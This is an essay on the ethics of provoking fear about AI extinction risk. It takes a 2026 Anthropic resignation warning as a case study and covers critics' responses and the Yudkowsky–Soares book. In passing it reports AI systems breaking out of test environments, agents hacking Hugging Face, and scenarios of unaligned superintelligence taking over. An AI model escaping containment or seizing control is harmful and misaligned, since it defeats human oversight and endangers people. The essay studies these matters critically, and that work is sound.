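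Some advocates want to stigmatize the people who lead, fund and work for AI companies, so that joining one becomes shameful. Moral criticism of powerful people is legitimate, and outrage may be fitting if the companies are endangering everyone. But a warning that condemns these people gives a frightened person someone to blame, which an estimate like "a 10% chance by 2050" doesn't. An advocate who names individuals therefore has more reason to say clearly what people should and should not do about them.

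Advocates should also avoid treating an attacker's fear as an excuse. Emerick discusses homeowners who shoot at strangers for knocking on the wrong door and then say they feared for their lives. He argues that such appeals to fear, sincere or not, help excuse the violence morally and sometimes legally. An advocate who called the attack on Altman's home understandable, given what AI companies are doing, would offer the same kind of excuse.

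### Why these harms leave the danger unchanged

Hours after the attack, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and also asked people to de-escalate their rhetoric. These are consistent. The fire was a reason to be careful about how one frightens people, but concluding from it that AI isn't dangerous would be the moralistic fallacy.

Emerick lists six standards for judging an emotion: what it motivates people to do, whether it fits, what it helps them understand, what judgement it expresses, whether it is pleasant to feel, and whether it supports justice or oppression. Any of these may matter most in a particular case. Lost sleep and violence count heavily against a fear by some of these standards, but they don't affect whether it fits. An advocate may therefore have to admit both that people have good reason to be afraid and that she shouldn't make them more afraid.

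The harm to people's judgement that Harbin describes is a partial exception. Suppose one of Ada's listeners begins with fear that fits a 10% chance of catastrophe. That fear leads him to read only about ways the world could end and to stop noticing encouraging evidence, until he believes the chance is 60%. His fear grows with his estimate, but the evidence doesn't warrant the increase, so his fear no longer fits.

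### The case for courage

An advocate who worries that her warnings will cause sleeplessness or firebombings may tone everything down, and that can mislead people too. Suppose Fay believes there is a 25% chance that AI will kill everyone. She tells a senator that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, and that companies should take responsibility for "tail risks". Both statements are true. But the senator leaves thinking she is worried about terrorism and unlikely accidents, when she is mainly worried that companies will build something nobody can control.

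Some people who work on AI safety think this kind of softening is common and call for more courage. They mean that Fay should tell the senator what she thinks the main danger is and how bad she thinks it is, not that she should frighten him as much as she can. If she expects disaster to be unlikely only because governments will come to their senses, she should say that things are going badly now.

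They also think softening often fails as a tactic. When a speaker seems ashamed of an opinion, people notice and treat the opinion as shameful. Senators who would have been willing to discuss extinction never get the chance, and some who share Fay's real worry may oppose her milder proposals. Saying "even a tiny chance is worth worrying about" can be especially damaging, because people have learned to ignore it after hearing it from cranks and salesmen. If Fay believes the chance is 25%, it also greatly understates her concern.

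Noggle's account supports part of this case. If Fay thinks the senator ought to be seriously afraid but tries to keep him only mildly concerned, she is moving his fear away from what she considers ideal. That is manipulation by the influencer's standard, as Ben's film is. She might reply that she is starting with terrorism because it is easier to understand, and plans to discuss loss of control next month. That would be a reasonable way to teach, provided she discusses it before the vote. If the senator had asked her only about biological weapons, answering just that question would not mislead him.

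Some critics of the case for courage are also worried about AI. One objection is that speakers shouldn't treat a belief as obvious when it isn't obvious to their audience. Supporters mostly accept this and agree that nobody should feign certainty, but they reply that people often let uncertainty about one question obscure their confidence about another. Fay may not know whether the chance of catastrophe is 25% or 90%, and still be sure that companies are taking a reckless gamble. If she spends ten minutes explaining the difference to the senator, he may never learn that she thinks either figure is far too high.

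Another objection is to what Fay would be asking for. Someone who puts the chance at 25% may think that a badly designed ban would make things worse, so he can't honestly just say "this must stop". One critic compares that demand to the one made by Iranian leftists, who confidently argued that the Shah's rule had to end but said too little about what should replace it. This objection doesn't justify understating the danger, because someone with this view can say he wishes nobody were building such systems and then explain why he opposes a particular ban.

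The evidence that frankness works is also weak. Advocates report that officials responded well when someone spoke plainly to them. Critics reply that this may show only which opinions officials find acceptable, and that officials have become more receptive mainly because AI has improved. The two sides also disagree about SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI safety that the governor vetoed in 2024. Some advocates think its supporters should have presented it openly as a response to the threat of extinction. Critics answer that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack and even less likely to pass. The critics may be right about that bill, but speakers have a duty not to misreport their beliefs, whether or not frankness wins votes.

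### Alarming estimates in a calm voice

Fay could also tell the senator everything she believes in the tone of someone reading out a bus timetable: "I think there's about a one in four chance that this kills everyone, including you." She would be leaving nothing out, but her voice wouldn't seem to match her words.

Whether this misleads him depends on what he takes her tone to mean. Patients expect doctors to sound calm when they discuss cancer, so they don't conclude that the cancer is harmless. Passengers in a storm watch the flight attendant's face because they assume she would look worried if the aircraft were in trouble. If she expects a crash and keeps smiling, she deceives them even if she says nothing. If Coxon is right that AI executives sound calmer in public, their calm is closer to the flight attendant's than to the doctor's, because people look to executives for signs of how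 serious the danger is.

Fay may be calm simply because she has lived with her estimate for ten years. She can keep her calm from misleading the senator by telling him, "I'm used to this, but I was terrified when I first worked it out." Then she doesn't have to act frightened, which would also mislead him.

If fear damages judgement as Harbin describes, a calm delivery has another advantage, because the senator can think about Fay's reasons before he decides how to feel about them. Fay can also help by saying "I think this race is far too dangerous", which states Fay's own belief and leaves him free to disagree, rather than "we can all agree that this is dangerous", which puts some pressure on him to go along.

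But Fay can't leave everything to him. If he nods at "one in four" and asks about lunch, he has either misunderstood her or reacted much too weakly. She then has to decide whether his reaction is any of her business.

### Whether anyone ought to be afraid

Fritz argues in *Why Fittingness Is Only Sometimes Demand-Like* that failing to feel a fitting emotion isn't always a mistake. Someone who feels no fear when she sees a wildfire raging near her home has fallen short in some way. But if she hears slightly worrying news about the stock market and doesn't worry, she seems to have made no mistake, even though a little worry would also have been fitting.

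Fritz explains the difference by saying that an object can merit an emotion at a range of strengths. He compares this to choosing curtains, where any blue from pale to deep may suit a room. Fear is demanded if the fitting range starts above zero, as it does for the wildfire, so feeling none would be unfitting. It is only permitted if the range includes zero, as it does for the stock market news.

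Fritz argues that a response can leave something out without getting it wrong, just as the bottom half of a photograph contains less detail than the whole but is equally accurate. Fritz is replying to the objection that a twinge of emotion always fits better than none because it registers something indifference misses. If a careless mistake costs you a few dollars in bank charges, a shrug doesn't reflect the loss as a twinge of regret would, but on Fritz's view that omission doesn't make the shrug inaccurate.

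A 10% chance of extinction seems to require fear, as the wildfire does. A 1% chance probably requires some fear too, since someone who considered it carefully and shrugged would be treating it like a bank charge. But if someone had good reason to put the chance at one in ten million, either indifference or slight concern might be fitting. Careful people can reach different estimates from the same evidence, so fear may be required for some of them and only permissible for others.

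Fritz applies this demand only to people who are aware of something and attend carefully to the features that merit emotion. Somebody who has never heard of AI risk isn't reacting wrongly to it, and neither, it seems, is a nurse who knows about it but is thinking about her patients. The demand also concerns only whether an emotion fits, so it can conflict with what is good for someone, as Fritz's work on anxiety shows. As Ferguson argues, Jonas wanted more than this when he wrote that people ought to fear for future generations.

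So the senator may be making a mistake when he hears "one in four" and asks about lunch. His mistake wouldn't entitle Fay to terrify him, just as Harbin's careful friend doesn't deserve to be frightened about COVID-19. But if she thinks his calm is a mistake, it would be disingenuous to tell him his feelings are entirely up to him. She can say, "I think that ought to scare you," and explain why if he asks. Fritz notes that people make similar complaints about amusement, as when someone insists to an unsmiling listener that a joke is funny.

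### What polls can and cannot measure

If 10% is a reasonable estimate, we might ask whether the public is afraid enough. Stanford's AI Index, which Rodriguez and colleagues quote, reported in April 2026 that most people thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, though nervousness was growing. Suppose a pollster also found that 70% of people were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone could consistently give both answers if she thought that AI is useful now but might kill her later.

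The 70% would not show how afraid the respondents were or how afraid they had reason to be, so it could not prove an advocate's claim that people have understood the danger or a critic's claim that scaremongering has worked. "Somewhat concerned" could describe someone who lies awake every night but dislikes strong language, or someone who had never considered the question until the pollster rang. It could also describe someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50%. Even if all of them felt the same amount of fear, it might fit one estimate and be far too weak for the other.

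The 30% who gave other answers would be just as hard to judge. Some may have studied the arguments and found them unconvincing, and others may never have heard them. A few may think extinction is quite likely and feel nothing about it, which Fritz would call unfitting.

A more useful survey would ask each person how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, how often she thinks about it and how she feels when she does. It could also ask her to compare that fear with her fear of something familiar, such as a serious operation. A respondent who put the chance at 40% and felt only slightly afraid would be too calm by her own estimate. But surveying more people wouldn't show whether 40% was a reasonable estimate, because that depends on the evidence about AI.

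## The test applied to the Anthropic resignation warning of September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who was 27, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had joined Anthropic only in July, according to the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he was leaving the industry altogether.

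### What Coxon wrote and who agreed

Coxon began by accusing both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", according to the text in South First's *‘AI could kill us all by the end of the decade’* (2026). He predicted systems that would soon be able to "hack anything". He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" that, by the end of the decade, it "could kill us all". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but tell him privately that they are afraid, and that no other human activity is as dangerous.

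He then explained why they carry on. He wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't taken in what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. He thought a private company had no right to launch such a gamble. In the last two posts, which were about what to do, he was hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down, but thought preventing a global race might take a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking researchers at the companies to consider calling for different conditions.

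By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, according to paddo. Jan Leike's similar warning when he left OpenAI in 2024 reached about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, suggests that people were more willing to listen this time because OpenAI's agents had recently hacked Hugging Face. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, offers the simpler explanation that "fear sells", but neither explanation shows whether the fear is fitting.

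Colleagues also backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. NDTV also quotes a follow-up in which Hubinger called the risk from present models low and said he worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

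Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps in the next few years, and that senior employees are generally the most worried. According to paddo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

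### How likely, and by when

Coxon also gave interviews to CNN, CBS, Fox and Axios. The Fox programme's summary of his interview, reproduced by The Daily Wire, differs from his posts in both the outcome and the condition.

| Speaker | What might happen | By when | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's posts | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | "Could" |
| Coxon on Fox, as the programme summarized it | AI becomes able to take over the world, if nobody slows development | End of the decade | "Could" |
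| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Marks | Extinction or something similarly bad | Next few years | "Could" |

Only Hubinger gave a number, a 10% chance over the ten years to September 2036. Most people took "the end of the decade" to mean 2030, a little over four years after the posts. If the yearly risk were constant, Hubinger's estimate would imply about 1.05% a year, or 4.4% by the end of 2030.

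The yearly risk probably isn't constant. Hubinger thinks it is low now and depends on AI that doesn't exist yet. If he expects such AI in 2028, most of his 10% risk might fall before 2031, but if he expects it in 2033, hardly any would. He also wrote "more than 10%", so his figure might be 11% or 40%. His reply supports Coxon's claim that developers think AI could kill everyone, but it doesn't show how many of them think this could happen by 2030.

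Some readers combined Coxon's date with Hubinger's number. paddo writes that Hubinger put the chance of extinction "this decade" at over 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also described the researchers as warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Neither man had claimed a 10% chance of extinction by the end of 2030, which would mean more than twice the yearly risk of a 10% chance over ten years.

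Coxon's posts also mix certainty and possibility. He wrote that these *will* soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything, and that they *could* kill us all. A hurried reader may take the killing to be as certain as the hacking. The claim that they will be able to hack "anything" also goes beyond the evidence. AI systems have broken out of test environments and into real companies, as Marks points out, but that doesn't show they will be able to break into every computer.

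### Whether the fear matches what Coxon believes

Coxon gives no probability of his own in his posts, so nobody can compare the fear they invite with his honest estimate. "Could kill us all" would be literally true if the chance were 1%. But someone who speaks of gambling with our lives, and of a danger greater than that from any other human activity, is asking for serious fear, of the kind that a 10% chance would merit. Coxon would therefore be misleading people if he privately thought the chance was one in a million, but he would not be exaggerating if he thought it was 10% or 30%.

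Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up that much money suggests that he believes what he is saying, but it is no evidence that he is right, since people have given up more for prophecies that proved false.

Critics have pointed out that the resignation was planned. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, which paddo takes as a sign of a press embargo, where a newspaper gets a story early and agrees when to print it. This shows only that Coxon wanted people to read his warning, not that he was lying. Others called him a Democratic operative, but without real evidence, according to Marcus (2026) in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*.

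The interviews made the warning more precise in one way and less precise in another. On Fox, Coxon said that AI was "possibly" the most dangerous technology humanity had created, a qualification missing from the post. The programme's summary also made the danger conditional on nobody slowing development. But he told CBS News (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill*, 2026) that what is happening "doesn't look that different" from *The Terminator*. People who have seen that film will imagine a skeletal robot with a gun. That image doesn't convey how likely the danger is, and it misrepresents the unaligned superintelligence that Hubinger fears.

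By the influencer's standard, then, there is no good evidence that Coxon manipulated anyone, but he can be faulted for carelessness about how likely the danger is. He could have fitted his own estimate into a post with a sentence such as "I think there is a 10% chance of this by 2036, and perhaps half that by 2030, unless the companies slow down."

Coxon might reply that he was writing for colleagues. His final post mentions a "superintelligent RL run", a term few people outside the industry would know. It means a large round of training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Researchers who have their own estimates don't need Coxon's to decide how afraid to be. But he began a media tour within a day, and by then he knew that most of his audience had no estimate.

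### Whether the evidence supports it

Coxon's posts make one claim about what developers believe and another about the danger itself. Evidence for the first claim appeared within hours. Fortune (2026) noted that resignations had been common in the industry, but that this time two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of what he said. Amodei also gave the claim some support, telling CBS News (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026) that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks.

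The phrase "the people building AI" is still too broad. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't deeply taken in the stakes. He may mean that they would agree that AI could kill everyone but, like Mason's Beatrice, are hardly moved by it. Or he may mean that they haven't thought about it much, in which case they don't earnestly believe it. Marcus accepts Coxon's account of what people at the two companies commonly think, but adds that presumably not everyone there thinks it.

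The fact that developers are afraid doesn't show that their fear is warranted. Hubinger, Marks and Coxon may have heard the same arguments in the same building, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Marks does give reasons that outsiders can examine. Unlike ordinary software, an AI can't be programmed to behave as its developers would like. Their training methods nudge it towards better behaviour but can't make it reliably safe. So far as there is a plan, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's systems. Whether that plan could work is a better test of Coxon's fear than how many colleagues share it.

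Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, thinks the fear is unwarranted. His headline denies that AI is going to kill all humans by 2030. That is consistent with Coxon's warning, because Coxon never said it would, and an event with a 4% chance probably won't happen. But Marcus also tells his readers and the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper that they needn't worry about it, which conflicts with Coxon's warning.

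Marcus argues that AI could cause human extinction only if machines wanted to take over the world, were superintelligent, and could not be unplugged. He doesn't believe that machines want this or soon will, and he expects superintelligence eventually but not yet. Even if all three conditions were met, he says, somebody would have to explain how a hostile superintelligence would kill every last person, and he has never seen anyone do this with sophistication. He thinks those who predict extinction underrate human beings and know nothing about how wars work.

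This is a good objection to "kill us all by the end of the decade". Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people, because it includes people on remote islands and in submarines. Four years is also a short time for people to build such a system and lose control of it, and for it to find and kill everyone. A person could reasonably think extinction by 2030 far less likely than a lesser disaster or extinction by 2100. In the 2026 forecasting panel, the median expert gave only a 1% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress was rapid.

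It is harder to conclude from this that there is no reason to worry. That would require a probability of extinction so small that indifference would be fitting, and Marcus's argument shows only that extinction takes several steps. He also assumes that superintelligence is some way off, but in November, two months after he wrote, the AI Futures Project forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027. Learning that AI might leave a few million people alive would not reassure Cooper much either. The lack of a convincing account of how everyone dies should lower the estimated probability of extinction, but not to zero.

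Marcus also complains that a decade of such warnings has made the companies richer and more powerful, because investors respond to each one with billions more, and that the safety research worried people paid for hasn't solved the central problem. If he is right, the people who issue warnings should think hard about how they do it, but his complaint doesn't show that superintelligence is any safer.

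### Whether he offered specifics and a remedy

Forlini complains that Coxon's posts are vague and offer no proof. He names no project to shut down and no leaders who should resign, publishes no emails or screenshots, and proposes no legislation. She writes that this makes him more likely to create anxiety than change. She quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that this would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News added that Coxon wasn't whistleblowing, since he revealed no secrets.

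Krietzberg is right about that, but a warning doesn't have to reveal a secret. Suppose an engineer resigns because her company is building houses on a flood plain. The map and the building plans are public, so she doesn't need a leaked email to say that people may drown. Much of Coxon's case is like this. Both companies say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence, and Hubinger has now said publicly that Anthropic has no plan for aligning it.

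Lorenz's complaint is stronger against Coxon's charge that executives say one thing to the press and another in private. Only someone who heard the private remarks can support that charge, and Coxon gave no names, dates or examples. He may have wanted to protect people who had confided in him, but he could have described one conversation without naming the speaker. Readers would then have known whether "fear" meant losing sleep or making a passing remark.

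Coxon proposed a temporary ban on improving capabilities and agreements between American companies to slow down. He also said on Fox that countries had no choice but to cooperate, because an arms race would be disastrous. Forlini wrongly says that Coxon doesn't tell people what to do. She treats his appeal to lab researchers as his main request and doesn't mention the ban or the agreements.

The remedy arguably lacks detail. Coxon wrote that preventing a global race "may require costly actions", and gave the ban as an example. He didn't say who would impose it, how long it would last, or what would count as an improvement. A ban on training larger models would be very different from a ban on any update that raises a test score. A legislator who wanted to act on the post would have to work out these details.

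Forlini's best evidence is a message from a friend, an arts and culture reporter, who asked Forlini what she thought about "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". A temporary ban might work, but the friend can't impose one. The posts gave her reason to think there was a remedy but no way to help carry it out. But other people were telling the public to call their legislators. paddo reports that Senator Ted Cruz called the posts "scary as hell" and that Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting a bill for a pause. So within days readers could find something to support, though not from Coxon.

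Forlini doesn't think he did more harm than good. She suggests that by leaving out the details he may have made it easier for others to speak, since they won't feel they have to prove everything first. That could be a benefit, but the public learns little more from twenty unexplained warnings by insiders than from one.

### Whether the warning is a sales pitch

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, replies that it can be "both alarmist and advertising". He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations. He argues that investors will pay that much only if they believe the technology is extraordinarily powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end humanity. An AI that can wipe out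 civilization, he writes, can surely also handle email. He compares Coxon's posts with an open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause, after which hundreds of billions of dollars flowed into the industry.

The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* had already made much the same charge against Anthropic. Ball goes further and sees the extinction story as something the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

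The history counts against Ball. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian legislators that people in his field had worried about extinction for decades, long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, according to openparliament.ca. The companies could therefore hardly have invented the fear, though they may have spread it. Krueger acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

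Serazio himself says that the risks can be real. A commercial benefit doesn't make fear unfitting, because it doesn't make the danger any smaller, but it is a reason to get a second opinion. Suppose a woman starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that AI is gravely dangerous. A disinterested scientist would be 90% likely to warn her if it were, and 10% likely if it weren't, so his warning should raise her estimate to 50%. An executive who profits from sounding alarmed might be 90% likely to warn her if the danger were grave and 60% likely if it weren't, so his warning should raise her estimate only to about 14%. If he would say the same thing in either case, she should stay at 10%, since his profits give her no reason to go lower.

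Coxon is closer to the scientist. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation. He may have other motives, since prominence can be valuable and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* observes that he went from obscurity to prominence overnight. But Serazio's charge doesn't depend on motives, because he writes that the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". If Anthropic's shares rise because of something Coxon wrote to stop Anthropic, that has no bearing on his honesty or on the estimate.

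It isn't clear whether the companies' interests favor sounding alarmed or calm about AI. Executives have reason to make AI sound powerful when they want investors and safe when they want to avoid a ban. Coxon complained that they sound too calm in public, and critics who think they sound too alarmed may be hearing the same people at different times.

### Agreeing with the warning and building anyway

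Some people also doubt Anthropic's staff because, they say, anyone who really thought there was a 10% chance of killing everyone would stop. The title of Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* even treats Hubinger's estimate as a threat.

A threat announces what someone intends to do, whereas Hubinger was predicting something he works to prevent. Someone can also believe the estimate and keep building. Suppose an executive thinks the chance of extinction is 20% if his company stops and careless rivals win, and 15% if it carries on. He can sincerely fear the 15% and still continue. But his justification depends entirely on the five-point difference, which he has a financial motive to believe in. Marks openly gives both commercial incentives and the race as reasons developers continue. People who learn that a company is taking such a risk with their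 lives without having asked them may find anger fitting as well as fear.

Amodei also does not fully agree with Coxon about the remedy. The day before his CNN interview, he published an essay in favour of slowing down. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two, if companies used it to improve alignment, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". But as paddo notes, Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon had suggested that halting progress for a time might be necessary. From this, paddo concludes that the two men agree about the danger but disagree about who should be in charge.

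That may be too cynical, since people who agree about a danger often disagree about what would reduce it. Still, a listener who becomes frightened because Amodei agrees with Coxon shouldn't assume that Amodei's plan is proportionate to her fear. "Greatly reduce" could mean a drop from 25% to 5% or only to 15%, and at 15% she would still have reason to ask for Coxon's ban.

### A book that claims near-certainty

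*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published a year before Coxon resigned, leaves much less doubt about what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. They give no date for the catastrophe because they claim it would follow no matter when somebody built superintelligence.

The title invites a fear that matches that belief, so by the influencer's standard the book isn't manipulative, whatever its effect on readers. It could still frighten people more than the evidence warrants. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review by someone who also worries about superintelligence, explains that the book's argument depends on an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself very quickly. The values people had tried to give it would become unrecognizable along the way, and keeping humans alive would not be the most efficient way to get what it wanted. The reviewer calls the explosion probably the most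 controversial premise among people who take the danger seriously. A reader who gives it only a 50% chance, and sees no other route to extinction, can't share the authors' near-certainty.

Another objection is to Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that this definition assumes the conclusion, since understanding something is different from acting on it, and an AI that only understood would not be trying to shape the world. The distinction is sound, but it is less reassuring because companies are selling agents, which carry out tasks.

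Marcus thinks the book succeeds as a call to take the risk seriously but that its account of how AI would extinguish humanity is weak. He could identify the part of the book that failed to convince him, but he had to guess at Coxon's argument, which he presumed was something like the book's. The book's warning is more extreme but in this respect easier to answer, because the book gives a probability and several hundred pages of reasons, while saying that something "could" happen commits a speaker to very little.

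In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international ban on research into superhuman AI, backed by force. Reason objects that this would put the world on a permanent wartime footing. Whether the ban is worth that depends largely on how likely extinction is without it. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain should accept almost any sacrifice to prevent it, while someone who puts the chance at 2% may reasonably look for a less drastic way to reduce the risk.

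Arc raises a point about two hopes that the authors play down. They think that a safe superintelligence would ultimately be good, and that people might one day re-engineer themselves to become intelligent enough to build it, but they give these hopes little space because they want as many allies as possible for stopping AI now. Playing them down doesn't make anyone too afraid, because they don't affect whether superintelligence would be fatal if somebody built it next year. They matter more to a reader deciding how long the ban should last, who may assume that the authors want it to be permanent.
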